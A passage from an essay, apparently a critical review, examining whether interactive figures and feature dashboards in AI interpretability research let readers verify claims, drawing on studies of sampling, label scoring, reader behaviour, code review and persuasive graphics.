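Showing every case within a defined range leaves no room for selecting examples from that range. To study addition, Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each feature they drew a grid showing which sums activate it, and on this narrow task the grid describes the feature's behaviour completely. The grids exposed mistakes in labels the researchers had based on ordinary text. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They also released an interface covering 2,931 addition features in their smaller test model, which would be hard to print in usable form. This is the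 strongest case for the idea that interactive formats make claims easier to verify, but few subjects can be covered completely. Nobody can list every way of asking a model for something harmful, and Ameisen and colleagues expect their labels to be worse there.

If readers can't inspect every feature, a random sample is the next best option. Suppose that 30% of an autoencoder's features are uninterpretable and that a reader would recognize one on sight. A reader who draws 20 features at random should see about six of them, and the chance of seeing none is 0.7²⁰, or about one in 1,250. An author who picks 20 features to illustrate a paper may leave out all the uninterpretable ones without being dishonest, because clear examples make better illustrations. Even if 20 random features all make sense, the share of uninterpretable ones could plausibly be as high as 14%, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.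 If 50 random features all make sense, that limit falls to about 6%.

Ameisen and colleagues show 50 randomly sampled features from various layers of each model. These are more useful for judging what a typical feature looks like than the thousands attached to the case studies, and they would work just as well in a printed appendix.

What the sample is drawn from also matters. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) took 10,000 features at random from an autoencoder with a million. They discarded features that fired too rarely to study and features that often stopped firing when their example texts were shortened, which left 2,061. The filter was reasonable for their experiment, but a "random feature" button that drew only from those 2,061 would never show about four in five of the features sampled.

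A live demo lets readers choose the input. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced the software behind Neuronpedia's attribution graphs. With it, users can change feature values as well as prompts. The release also included graphs that the researchers had not yet analysed, so they can't have chosen those graphs for their clear results.

Letting readers type their own prompts does change which examples get examined, but readers don't choose at random. They tend to type whatever comes to mind, which after reading about Dallas may be another question about a state capital. Because the demo runs only on open models, it adds little to the range of cases on which a claim about Claude is checked.

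### What a feature dashboard contains

A feature dashboard is the panel that opens when a reader clicks on a feature. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds one by running the model over a large collection of text and recording how strongly the feature fires on each passage. The software then sorts the passages into bands by strength and shows a few random passages from each. The panel usually lists the output tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, and often includes a short label written by a person or a language model. *DECODE* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which most people would label as typos.

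Hanna and colleagues note that the strongest examples are typically the most informative. They are also the most likely to mislead. The classic demonstration of this is a study of BERT, an early language model from Google.

### The BERT illusion

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who searched only one of these sources would have found a clear and consistent meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the source.

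To see how common this was, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained the top sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Others contained the top sentences for one of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and 29 sets contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not which condition it belonged to.

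Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, 82% of the random-direction sets and 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the top sentences did tend to have something in common, but about as often for random directions as for neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region for each dataset. Nearby sentences also tend to be about similar things, which gives each top ten a theme. Some annotators saw patterns more readily than others. One found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 in 40 sets.

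The researchers did find some patterns that held in all four datasets. They counted how often common words appeared as a neuron's activation increased. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall, but only 1.9% did so in all four.

The figure of 2.5 does not carry over to current features, because the study examined a single summary of each sentence in an old model, and researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly to get away from units with several meanings. The problem with the display still applies, however. A reader could have browsed Quora examples for all 768 neurons without ever seeing the historical events. A menu for switching datasets would have revealed them immediately, provided the authors had run the other datasets.

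### Below the strongest examples, and outside them

More recent work has looked at the rest of a feature's activation range. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had a language model write labels for over 500 features. They tested each label on 100 texts that activated the feature, ten from each tenth of its range, and 100 that did not. Labels based only on the strongest examples were concise and good at ruling out texts that should not activate the feature, but they missed more of the weaker activations. Testing only on strong examples would have hidden these misses. Labels based on the whole range had the opposite fault and could be too broad to mean much.

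*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) similarly reports that different concepts often occupy different parts of an ordinary neuron's activation range. A dashboard that includes examples with activations down to zero, as the one from Ameisen and colleagues does, lets a reader see evidence of this that a short list of examples in a static paper would omit.

Even a full range of examples contains only texts on which the feature fired. If a feature labeled "harmful requests" doesn't fire on half of all harmful requests, its dashboard may look perfect because the missed requests never appear. Tian and colleagues measured this by having a language model write new texts resembling a feature's examples and checking whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features whose labels had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or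 fewer.

To check whether the new texts were just poor imitations, the researchers gave human judges 62 of the failures, mixed with real examples and texts for unrelated features. The judges rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. About 6% of well-labeled features is a small share, but the filtering described above may have favoured simpler features. The average also got worse as autoencoders got larger.

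Some features have hardly any examples to display. In one large autoencoder for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens split into 256-token passages. With 1,024-token passages, only 5% never fired. Passage length, which a reader is unlikely to think about, determined whether some of those features had any examples to display.

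Dashboard designers make other choices too. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) describe Neuronpedia's displays for a small OpenAI model trained on Python code. The usual labeling software produced descriptions like "snippets of code", so the team wrote a new version that gave more specific ones. They also simplified the code samples, because ordinary ones contained comments and names the model had never learned, which made the strongest examples hard to interpret. And they displayed negative activations separately, because these carry meaning in this model. One neuron, for example, activates positively on the keyword "for" and negatively on the function "sorted". These choices seem sensible, and the post explains them, but a reader who sees only the finished dashboard would not know how much the team adjusted to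 make the neurons readable.

### Labels and their scores

Readers often take in only the label on a dashboard, especially when the label sits on a node in a larger diagram. Even an accurate label may not distinguish a feature from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labeled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and a much smaller model. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features in 18 layers. The researchers who labeled them noted that some of these features fire mainly in algebra or in scientific writing, which the label leaves out.

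Features can reasonably share a label, since a model may have many features for plural nouns. The shared label becomes a problem when a paper says that the model uses "the plural noun feature" and readers assume there is just one. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, therefore recommends that descriptions distinguish a feature from its neighbours and that researchers test them on examples they did not use to write them. An interactive page could help distinguish neighbouring features. Lin and colleagues mention a community tool that puts two Neuronpedia features side by side, which is more useful for this purpose than a longer list of examples for either one.

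Labels can also be too broad for their features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some of them.

Many dashboards put a score next to the label, but some scores can't distinguish an accurate label from one that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. Recall, the share of activating cases that a label covers, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal".

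Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a fault in scores stored on Neuronpedia. The scores come from a test in which a language model reads a label and a text with some words marked, then decides whether the marked words fit the label. The software had marked an average of 3.6 words in texts that did not activate the feature and 1.9 in texts that did. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number of marks in the non-activating texts, reached an accuracy of 0.969 without using the labels, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read them.

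The labels still carry some information. On texts without such clues, a scoring model's predictions correlated with the features' real activity at 0.331 when it had the right label and at 0.013 when the labels were shuffled. Chen also did not find that the fault changes which features rank above others. But a stored score of 0.85, for example, is not a reliable measure of how good a label is.

Scores also affect selection when authors use them to decide which features to display. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features in two models with four methods, changing one part of the procedure at a time. One change was to draw a different random set of example texts from the same source. With three of the four methods, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as chance would produce,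 or less. A gallery of an autoencoder's "most interpretable" features may therefore depend a good deal on chance, even if its authors chose the features by a fixed rule without looking at them.

### The choices behind an attribution graph

An attribution graph involves further decisions beyond those behind each dashboard. To decide which nodes to prune, the software makes all the arrow weights non-negative and scales them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. The total influence of each node on every other is then B = A + A² + A³ + …, where A is the matrix of scaled weights and gives the direct effects, A² gives the effects through one intermediate node, and so on. The pruning threshold is roughly the share of the influence on the output that the remaining nodes account for. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to balance detail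 against readability.

The graph for one prompt about an acronym was published at four settings. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, and anything removed counts as unexplained.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes in the graph | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
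| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A reader can compare these four versions to see whether a supposed step in the computation depends on the threshold. This is a good use of an interactive format, but it works because the authors published all four. The slider in the viewer that Hanna and colleagues describe only filters a graph that has already been pruned. To recover what pruning removed, someone has to prune the original graph again with a looser setting, which their software allows.

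Ameisen and colleagues then group the remaining features by hand, sometimes because they fire on similar texts and sometimes because they have similar effects, depending on the mechanism they want to describe. They tried to automate this step, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. In a graph explaining how the model identifies basketball as Michael Jordan's sport, the group for Jordan's name includes a feature that fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. They kept it because it also responds to the name and matters on this prompt. Readers can open the group in the interactive version, find the "synergy" feature and decide whether to accept it. The static diagram shows only a box about Michael Jordan.

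Ameisen and colleagues did not score their groupings and left readers to judge whether they make sense. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because they had deliberately left out necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that recognize a maths problem. The diagram that most readers look at therefore has no completeness score, although the larger graph behind it does.

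Error nodes correct for whatever the transcoder misses. They have arrows going out but none coming in, and nobody can label them. In most of the published examples, the researchers could find a mechanism despite these nodes. But when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Readers can see that features related to refusal were active, but can't trace what activated them. The interactive figure at least shows this gap, which a tidy diagram of the same refusal would not.

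Other gaps are not marked in the figures. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, the graphs can show that information moved from one word to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model which of three dates was the year the Second World War ended, and it correctly picked option B. The graph linked the answer to features that fire on the correct option but did not show how the model knew which option was correct. Lin and colleagues report that Neuronpedia can now generate graphs that include attention for one small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, with the Dallas prompt as an example.

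By default, the graphs also omit inactive features, even if their inactivity explains the answer. A familiar name, for instance, suppresses features that would otherwise make the model decline to answer. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. A reader with only the Jordan graph could click on every node without learning that the suppressed features exist.

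## Whether readers use the controls

The case for interactive formats depends on a second premise, that readers use the controls. Most of the evidence on this is click counts, which don't distinguish between operating a figure, exploring it and testing its claim. A reader operates a figure by making it respond, for example by opening the "Texas" node in the Dallas graph. Exploring means changing something to learn from the result, such as hiding weak arrows to see which routes remain. To test the claim, a reader has to decide what would count against it and look for it, perhaps by searching the example texts of the "Texas" features for passages about Oklahoma.

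In *Tell don't just show*, Sarma and Kay make a similar distinction between operating and exploring. They call an interaction trivial if it only brings up information the designer has already set out, such as the exact value of a bar when the pointer hovers over it. They also warn that time spent digging through data is a poor proxy for learning, because people can dig without finding anything useful. It is a worse proxy for testing, because two readers may click on the same nodes in the same order, one out of curiosity and the other hoping to prove the authors wrong, and their click logs would be identical.

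### Fifty thousand visits to three articles

Publishers rarely release data on how people use interactive articles, so Conlen, Kale and Heer (2019) collected their own in *Capture & Analysis of Active Reading Behaviors for Interactive Articles*. They used Idyll, a language for writing such articles, which stores everything a reader can change in variables. They logged each change to those variables, along with scrolling and time, so that they could reconstruct what each visitor did. They promoted three articles on social media and recorded over 50,000 visits.

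*Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles* (Conlen, 2021) gives detailed results for three articles. One taught two musical rhythms, another taught guitar tuning, and the third explained dimensionality reduction, which means plotting items in two dimensions when each item has many measurements. The figures below are for desktop computers because many of the controls did not work on phones.

| Article | Desktop visits | Median time on page | Reached the last section | Use of a main control |
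|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical rhythms | 4,456 | 86 seconds | 73% | 85% played the beats |
| Dimensionality reduction | 3,170 | 116 seconds | 76% | 45% opened an algorithm's details |
| Guitar tuning | 27,603 | 78 seconds | 45% | 23% tuned all six strings |

The article on dimensionality reduction is the closest to interpretability research. Two doctoral students wrote it for a 2018 workshop on visualization for AI explainability, using artworks from the Metropolitan Museum of Art as data. Readers could hover over an artwork for details, move a slider that changed one of the layouts, and press buttons to redraw the plot with different algorithms. About 45% of readers pressed a button, but only about 15% pressed one and then interacted with the redrawn plot. About 5% alternated between moving the slider and looking at artworks, which is how a reader would find out what the slider does. Readers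 who used the slider mostly dragged it to the other end.

Forty-five percent of readers operated the figure, and between 5% and 15% explored it, depending on how exploration is defined. It is impossible to tell from the log how many tested anything. Readers had little to test because the article taught standard methods and made no new claim.

Many visitors to all three articles scrolled quickly to the bottom and left. Others previewed the page this way before going back to read properly, and some readers of the rhythm article moved back and forth to compare sections. Conlen found that behaviour among those who interacted varied along a continuum, rather than dividing them into separate groups of skimmers and enthusiasts.

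Readers mostly used the controls that the text was about. Readers of the guitar article made a median of 42 tuning adjustments, but only 14% played an example of beat frequencies, a more advanced way to tune, and 2% adjusted that example. This pattern would limit verification if it holds for interpretability articles, where the controls most useful for checking tend to be optional, like the interface to the Dallas graph. Readers would probably use a button for a feature's weaker examples about as rarely as they used the beat frequency example.

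This result may not carry over to interpretability researchers. Most visitors came across a page online and spent a minute or two on it, whereas a researcher deciding whether to build on a published circuit has far more reason to look closely. Conlen and colleagues could not identify the experts among their anonymous visitors and had no static versions for comparison. In a dissertation that includes a review of sixty interactive articles, Conlen concedes that there is "limited empirical evaluation" of whether the form works. One of the few other numbers Conlen could cite came from the New York Times.

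### The 85 percent who ignored the graphics

In 2016 Gregor Aisch, then a graphics editor at the Times, said in a talk that few readers clicked on the newspaper's interactive graphics. According to FlowingData's *Interactive or not to interactive visualization?*, only 10 to 15 percent of visitors "actually click on anything". In repeating the figure, Brandknew's *The Problem With Interactive Graphics* changed the claim to say that readers interact with only 10% to 15% of the graphics, and added that 85% of visitors "simply ignore interactive infographics altogether".

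Aisch (*In Defense of Interactive Graphics*, 2017) explained that the 15% figure was the share of readers who clicked one prominent button in a couple of graphics from 2015. The other 85% looked at the graphics without clicking that button, and some may well have used other controls. Aisch advised against hiding crucial information behind clicks but did not advise giving up on interaction, since "15% of readers aren't nobody".

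The number spread more widely than the correction. Conlen writes that it became a rule of thumb among designers, and that many of them avoid interactive graphics because of it. *Four Recent Developments in News Graphics*, a later handbook chapter, gives an estimate that 10–20% of readers use interactive features. The Times had other reasons to make fewer interactive graphics. Archie Tse, its deputy graphics editor, said that readers weren't getting to all the content behind tabs and sliders and "just want to scroll", The Mario Blog reported.

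In Conlen's three articles, use ranged from 85% for the rhythms to 2% for the beat frequencies, so the click rate for one button is a poor guide to interactive graphics in general. But both sets of data suggest that authors should not count on most readers seeing evidence that takes an extra click to reach.

### What researchers say they do

Scientists like the idea of interactive figures, though many have little experience with them. Samota and Davey (2021), in *Knowledge and Attitudes Among Life Scientists Toward Reproducibility Within Journal Articles*, surveyed 251 life scientists in 2016 and 2017, including 112 at a group of institutes in Norwich, England, and 139 who had published in the journal eLife. Most saw a benefit in interactive figures for both authors and readers, but 61% said that being able to publish one would not affect their choice of journal. Of the 114 who described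 what they thought an interactive figure was, about a quarter indicated that they had never seen or used one.

The eLife authors also chose from a list of ways to make research more reproducible. Detailed descriptions of methods came first, chosen by 91%, while 53% chose well-documented source code. Most had some experience of checking, since 60% said they had successfully reproduced a published result and another 23% said they had tried and failed. The response rates were only 15% in Norwich and 8% among eLife authors, and people who care about reproducibility were probably more likely to reply.

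Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz (2022), in *A survey of researchers' code sharing and code reuse practices*, asked 188 researchers, mostly in computational biology and related fields, how they used the code behind published articles. Three-quarters looked at it at least occasionally, and 39% frequently. Of the 178 who gave reasons, 70% wanted to understand the article better and 48% wanted to reuse the code. Only 21% wanted to assess the quality of the research, including 12% who wanted to repeat the analysis on their own data. The true share who wanted to check the work is probably higher, because Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz counted some people who wanted to verify the code under "understanding".

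The respondents also rated the features of a prototype interactive notebook from 0 to 100. They valued having the code, data and figures in one place (81) more than being able to change a figure's parameters (63).

### Whether reviewers run the code

Peer reviewers are supposed to look for errors, so they should be among the people most likely to test supplied code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of reviewers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, a leading venue for machine learning. Reviewers said that code had been provided in 5,298 responses. They had looked at the code in 2,255 of these (43%) and found it useful for the review in 1,315.

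Pineau and colleagues were pleasantly surprised by how many reviewers had looked at the code, since the conference did not expect them to use it. But the survey asked whether reviewers had looked at the code, not whether they had run it, so someone who glanced at a single file could truthfully answer yes. At ICML, another large machine learning conference, 18.3% of the reviewers surveyed that year had been able to look at code and found it useful, according to *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023).

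NeurIPS papers with code also received higher review scores. This may be because careful authors write better papers and are more willing to share their code. But more than half the time, reviewers gave their scores without opening the code, so its presence alone may have reassured some of them. The opposing thesis predicts the same effect for interactive figures.

There is less evidence from recent years, but it suggests the same conclusion. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, describe 74 submissions they handled for computer vision conferences between 2024 and 2026. Sixteen came with code. Two of the 48 reviews of those papers mentioned the code, and both only thanked the authors for the effort. The sample is small and comes from one field, and reviewers may have read code without saying so.

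Lack of time is the usual explanation. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) argues that reviewers can rarely rebuild the authors' software environment and run every experiment, and proposes that conferences evaluate the code before the written paper. *CODECHECK* would instead give the job of running it to a separate person, on the grounds that reviewers already have too much to do. (AI reviewers are less reluctant: an expert quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) credited one with finding a problem in raw code that a human reviewer "would not open".)

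Software can get checked during review when a conference assigns someone to do it. *Guidelines for writing and reviewing software in computer algebra* (2025) describes conferences that announced in advance that they would review software, gave authors another chance to submit missing code, and had it installed and run. Of 39 pieces of software in the accepted papers, 36 came with the code used in the paper and 35 installed properly. The checks can also be quick. When Hicsonmez and colleagues asked five experienced reviewers to verify the calculation of a paper's reported scores from its saved results, a short script took about five minutes and a longer one up to an hour. Such a check could catch a mistake in the score beside a feature's label, though it would not show that the label is right.

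### Why a few checkers might be enough

Low usage matters less if a few competent readers check the claim and report what they find. Aisch describes a Times chart of election results for right-wing and far-right parties in 20 European countries, which let readers hover over the bars to see party names and vote shares. Some readers checked these details against what they knew about their own countries, and the Times had to publish a record number of corrections. Aisch thinks nobody would have spotted the errors without the hover labels.

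The case has two features that interpretability lacks. Readers already knew which parties their neighbours had voted for, whereas nobody knows independently what a feature in Claude represents. The Times also had an established way to receive and publish corrections. (A printed table of the same names and numbers might have exposed the errors just as well, if there had been room for it.)

Suppose that 10,000 people read an article containing a serious flaw, 12% of them use the interactive figure, and 1% of those users look for failures. That makes 12 checkers. If each has an independent 0.2 chance of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 0.93. The article therefore gets a fairly good test, but the 9,988 readers who didn't check depend on corrections to learn of the flaw.

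But other readers learn of a flaw only if someone who finds it reports it. If only one finder in ten publishes, each checker has a 0.02 chance of finding and reporting the flaw. With 12 checkers, the chance that other readers learn of it falls to 1 − 0.98¹², or about 0.22. In general, if each of n checkers finds the flaw with chance p and then reports it with chance r, the chance that other readers learn of it is 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ.

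| Checkers | Share of finders who report | Chance that others learn of the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | All | 0.93 |
| 12 | One in two | 0.72 |
| 12 | One in ten | 0.22 |
| 60 | One in ten | 0.70 |

Getting half of the people who find a problem to report it, instead of a tenth, would help about as much as having five times as many checkers, and is probably much easier. At the same rates of use, 60 checkers would require 50,000 readers, and few interpretability papers are likely to have that many.

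The calculation also assumes that the checkers succeed or fail independently, which makes the result too optimistic when they all look at the same figure. Suppose half of all flaws are visible in the figure, where each checker has a 0.4 chance of finding them, and the other half lie in prompts the authors left out. Each checker still has a 0.2 chance on average, but the chance that anyone finds the flaw drops from 0.93 to 0.50, and extra checkers barely improve it.

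Nobody has measured the reporting rate for interpretability articles. Public code repositories give a rough idea of how often people complain, since anyone with an account can usually post a problem there. Hicsonmez and colleagues had a language model examine the repositories of papers from large conferences. It found reproducibility complaints for 43 of the 2,608 NeurIPS papers from 2025 with available code, or fewer than 2%. The share was about the same for papers from 2021, so the newer papers' age doesn't fully explain their low rate. The code might work well, few people might have tried it, or users might have written privately to the authors.

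Readers who find a failure may not report it because writing it up takes time and earns little credit. They may also suspect that the mistake is their own, as Nanda's team did when two of its tests on the open Qwen model failed. A comment channel can make reporting easier by accepting short, tentative reports. In an interactive article, the reader could send a link that reopens the figure with the same prompt, settings and selected nodes, so the authors would not have to guess what the reader saw. The report should appear beside the figure, as unresolved objections could in Distill's margins, because few readers will search a separate page for it.

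The channel should also accept reports from people who looked for a flaw and found none. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an article without objections has been seriously checked by 12 people or by none. Suppose that 30% of articles contain a serious flaw and that 12 people check an article without reporting one. If everyone who found a flaw reported it, the probability that the article has a flaw would fall to about 3%. If only one in ten did, it would fall only to about 25%, and the lack of objections would be weak evidence that the article is sound.

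To expose flaws in what a paper leaves out, a reader's comment has to request more material, such as the poems in which Lindsey and colleagues found no planned rhyme. Such requests can be powerful when they come from someone with authority. *CODECHECK* recounts how an editor asked for the raw data behind 41 papers before sending them to reviewers. Authors withdrew 21 of the papers, and the journal eventually rejected 19 of the other 20. A reader who makes the same request on a laboratory's own website can't reject the paper, so the laboratory can decline.

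## Whether interactive displays improve judgement or only confidence

Readers who use the controls may still judge the evidence badly. The third premise requires an interactive figure to make them better at telling true claims from false ones. A figure that only makes them more willing to accept claims in general does not meet that standard, though they may well feel better informed.

### Discrimination and readiness to accept

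Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory, which Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* traces to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator can catch more enemy planes by learning to read the screen better or by reporting every blip, but reporting every blip also produces more false alarms.

Suppose that each claim strikes a reader as more or less plausible, that true claims seem more plausible on average, and that the reader accepts everything above some cut-off. Discrimination is how far apart the true and false claims lie on that scale. If H is the share of true claims a reader accepts and F is the share of false claims, the usual measure of discrimination is

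d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the reader can't tell true claims from false ones at all. The matching measure of readiness is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which falls as the reader accepts more claims of both kinds. The numbers below are invented.

| | Static paper | Interactive article |
|---|---|---|
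| True claims accepted | 80% | 90% |
| False claims accepted | 50% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Readiness (c; lower means readier) | −0.42 | −0.90 |

Readers of the interactive article are more convinced of its claims and slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Counting their correct answers might not reveal this. If half the claims are true, readers of the static paper judge 65% correctly and readers of the interactive article 60%. If 90% are true, the interactive readers do better, with 84% against 77%. They do better whenever more than two-thirds of the claims are true, but only because they accept claims more often. A test that used only sound papers would therefore make almost any persuasive format look good.

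Research on fake news has already faced this problem. Several studies reported that browser games such as *Bad News*, which show players the tricks of misinformation, help people to spot it. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five of these studies. When the true and fake items were comparable, players became more likely to call any item false but no better at telling the two apart. According to Stafford, an independent study in 2024 supported their finding, but in 2025 supporters of this kind of training pooled 33 of their own experiments, with over 37,000 participants, and found better discrimination and no general rise in distrust. Stafford finds the larger analysis fairly persuasive but worries that experiments from one research group may share a flaw.

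Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also warn that c can change either because people have lowered their standards or because every item has come to seem more plausible. The second explanation seems more likely with an interactive figure, since readers can keep the same standards and still be more impressed by what they see.

### Virtual witnessing

*Pump and Circumstance* (Shapin, 1984) describes how reports convinced people who had not seen the experiment. In the 1660s, Robert Boyle was trying to establish facts about air with a pump that emptied a glass vessel. The pump was expensive and hard to operate, and only a handful existed in the decade after its invention. Boyle thought a fact needed many witnesses. He could get them by performing experiments in front of an audience at the Royal Society, or by publishing instructions so that others could repeat the work. Shapin considers a third way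 far more important. He calls it virtual witnessing, in which a report is so vivid that readers can picture the experiment and don't need to see or repeat it.

Boyle made the reports long on purpose. They described procedures in detail, admitted failed trials and included costly engravings, one of which showed a mouse dead in the vessel. Boyle wrote that with such a record, readers "need not reiterate themselves an experiment" to have a clear idea of it. Few readers repeated the experiments, and seven years after the first trials, Boyle had heard of only one or two other working pumps.

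An interactive attribution graph fits this description well. Readers who open the "Texas" node see the example texts in far more detail than an engraving could provide, and may feel that they have watched the model use the concept of Texas. But the graph records an earlier run, which the authors chose to show. Shapin makes the same point about Boyle, whose longest reports still included only some of the circumstances that might have mattered.

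A live demo comes closer to solving the problem of virtual witnessing, because a reader who types a new prompt may get a result that the authors have never seen and would not like. Like someone allowed to use Boyle's air pump, the reader can run the experiment, but the authors' equipment may still have the same flaws. Released code also lets readers run new tests.

Readers can't always tell from the page whether an interactive article will prompt them to run a test of their own or make them feel that they needn't bother, which would make it a case of virtual witnessing. Shapin notes that the same details that let some readers repeat an experiment let others imagine it and move on.

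Boyle left "a conspicuous interval" between his account of an experiment and his thoughts about what it meant, so that readers could take the account without the interpretation. This habit would suit interpretability articles. Feature dashboards often do the opposite by putting the label, which is an interpretation, directly on top of the data.

### Brain images and bar charts

Experiments should be able to show whether vivid displays persuade people regardless of the evidence. In the best-known attempt, McCabe and Castel reported in 2008 that a picture of a brain makes the text beside it more credible. Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis* describes their first experiment, in which 156 students each read three articles, one with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated how much scientific sense they made. The third experiment produced the largest effect.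 People read a BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies, with or without a picture of frontal lobe activity, and rated their agreement with its conclusion from 1 to 4. Those who saw the picture rated their agreement 0.26 points higher.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, set out to build on this finding but could not reproduce it. They ran ten replications with 1,971 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the effect shrank to 0.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14). By then, many writers had cited the original study as proof that brain images mislead people.

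A related finding about words held up better. Weisberg and colleagues found, also in 2008, that bad explanations of psychological phenomena seem more satisfying when they contain neuroscience language. Michael and colleagues repeated this five times and estimated the effect at 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. In the original study, the language had little or no effect on good explanations. If only bad explanations gain, readers find it harder to tell them from good ones, which is worse than becoming more credulous about all explanations. The psychologist Cayce Hook reached a similar view after separate experiments, telling Munoz, who was writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that neuroscience may have special persuasive power but the images are not necessarily its source.

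By analogy, a word like "planning" on a node may do more to convince readers than the graph around it. But interactive figures could still persuade readers even though brain images don't. Michael and colleagues suggest that brain scans don't persuade because most people can't connect them with anything they know. Pictures that help people understand something also make related ideas feel familiar, and people tend to take that feeling as a sign of truth. An interactive figure that explains a circuit is a picture of this more persuasive kind.

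In 2014 Tal and Wansink told people about a new drug that reduced the share of people catching a cold from 87% to 47%, and showed some of them a bar chart of the same two numbers. Of those who saw the chart, 28 of 29 believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 21 of 31 who didn't see it. Because the chart added no information, Tal and Wansink concluded that it persuaded people by looking scientific.

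Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart had simply helped people take in numbers that the text spelled out in words. They ran four replications with 623 people and added a test of understanding. Participants imagined 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, then estimated how many would still catch one with it. For the original numbers, the best answer is 11. In the first replication, 90% of those without the chart and 87% of those with it believed in the drug, so there was no sign that the chart persuaded people. But the average error on the test was about a third smaller with the chart. Across all four replications, the chart probably improved understanding slightly and, if anything, made people believe in the drug less. FORRT's *Blinded with science*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt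 to repeat the original.

Dragicevic and Jansen conclude that to show that a chart biases people, researchers also have to show that it doesn't help them understand. The same standard should apply to criticism of interactive formats. If more readers accept a claim in the interactive version, the reason may be that the claim is true and readers of the static version did not follow it.

### Graphics that readers can operate

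Jia and Sundar (2024), in *Vivid and Engaging*, tested interactivity more directly. They had 169 people, about two-thirds of them students, read news articles on climate change and same-sex marriage that presented statistics as text, a static graphic or an interactive graphic. Some readers also saw individual examples that agreed with the statistics, while others saw examples that conflicted with them. Readers tend to rely more on such examples than on the statistics. Royal (2023), in *Review of Vivid and Engaging*, illustrates this with a story about farmers in which most of the quotations describe hardship, although only a third of farmers are struggling.

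The interactive graphics led readers to process the statistics more systematically, which was associated with a more accurate picture of the issue. This is the best evidence here for the third premise, since it suggests that interactivity helps people discount unrepresentative examples. However, the experiment did not vary whether the statistics were right, so a reader who just trusted the graphic more would also have scored as more accurate.

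In interpretability articles, the interactive figure usually shows a vivid example, such as the Dallas graph, while the method's success rate appears only in the text. If interactivity makes readers focus on the figure, it may draw their attention away from the success rate, which they need to judge how typical the example is.

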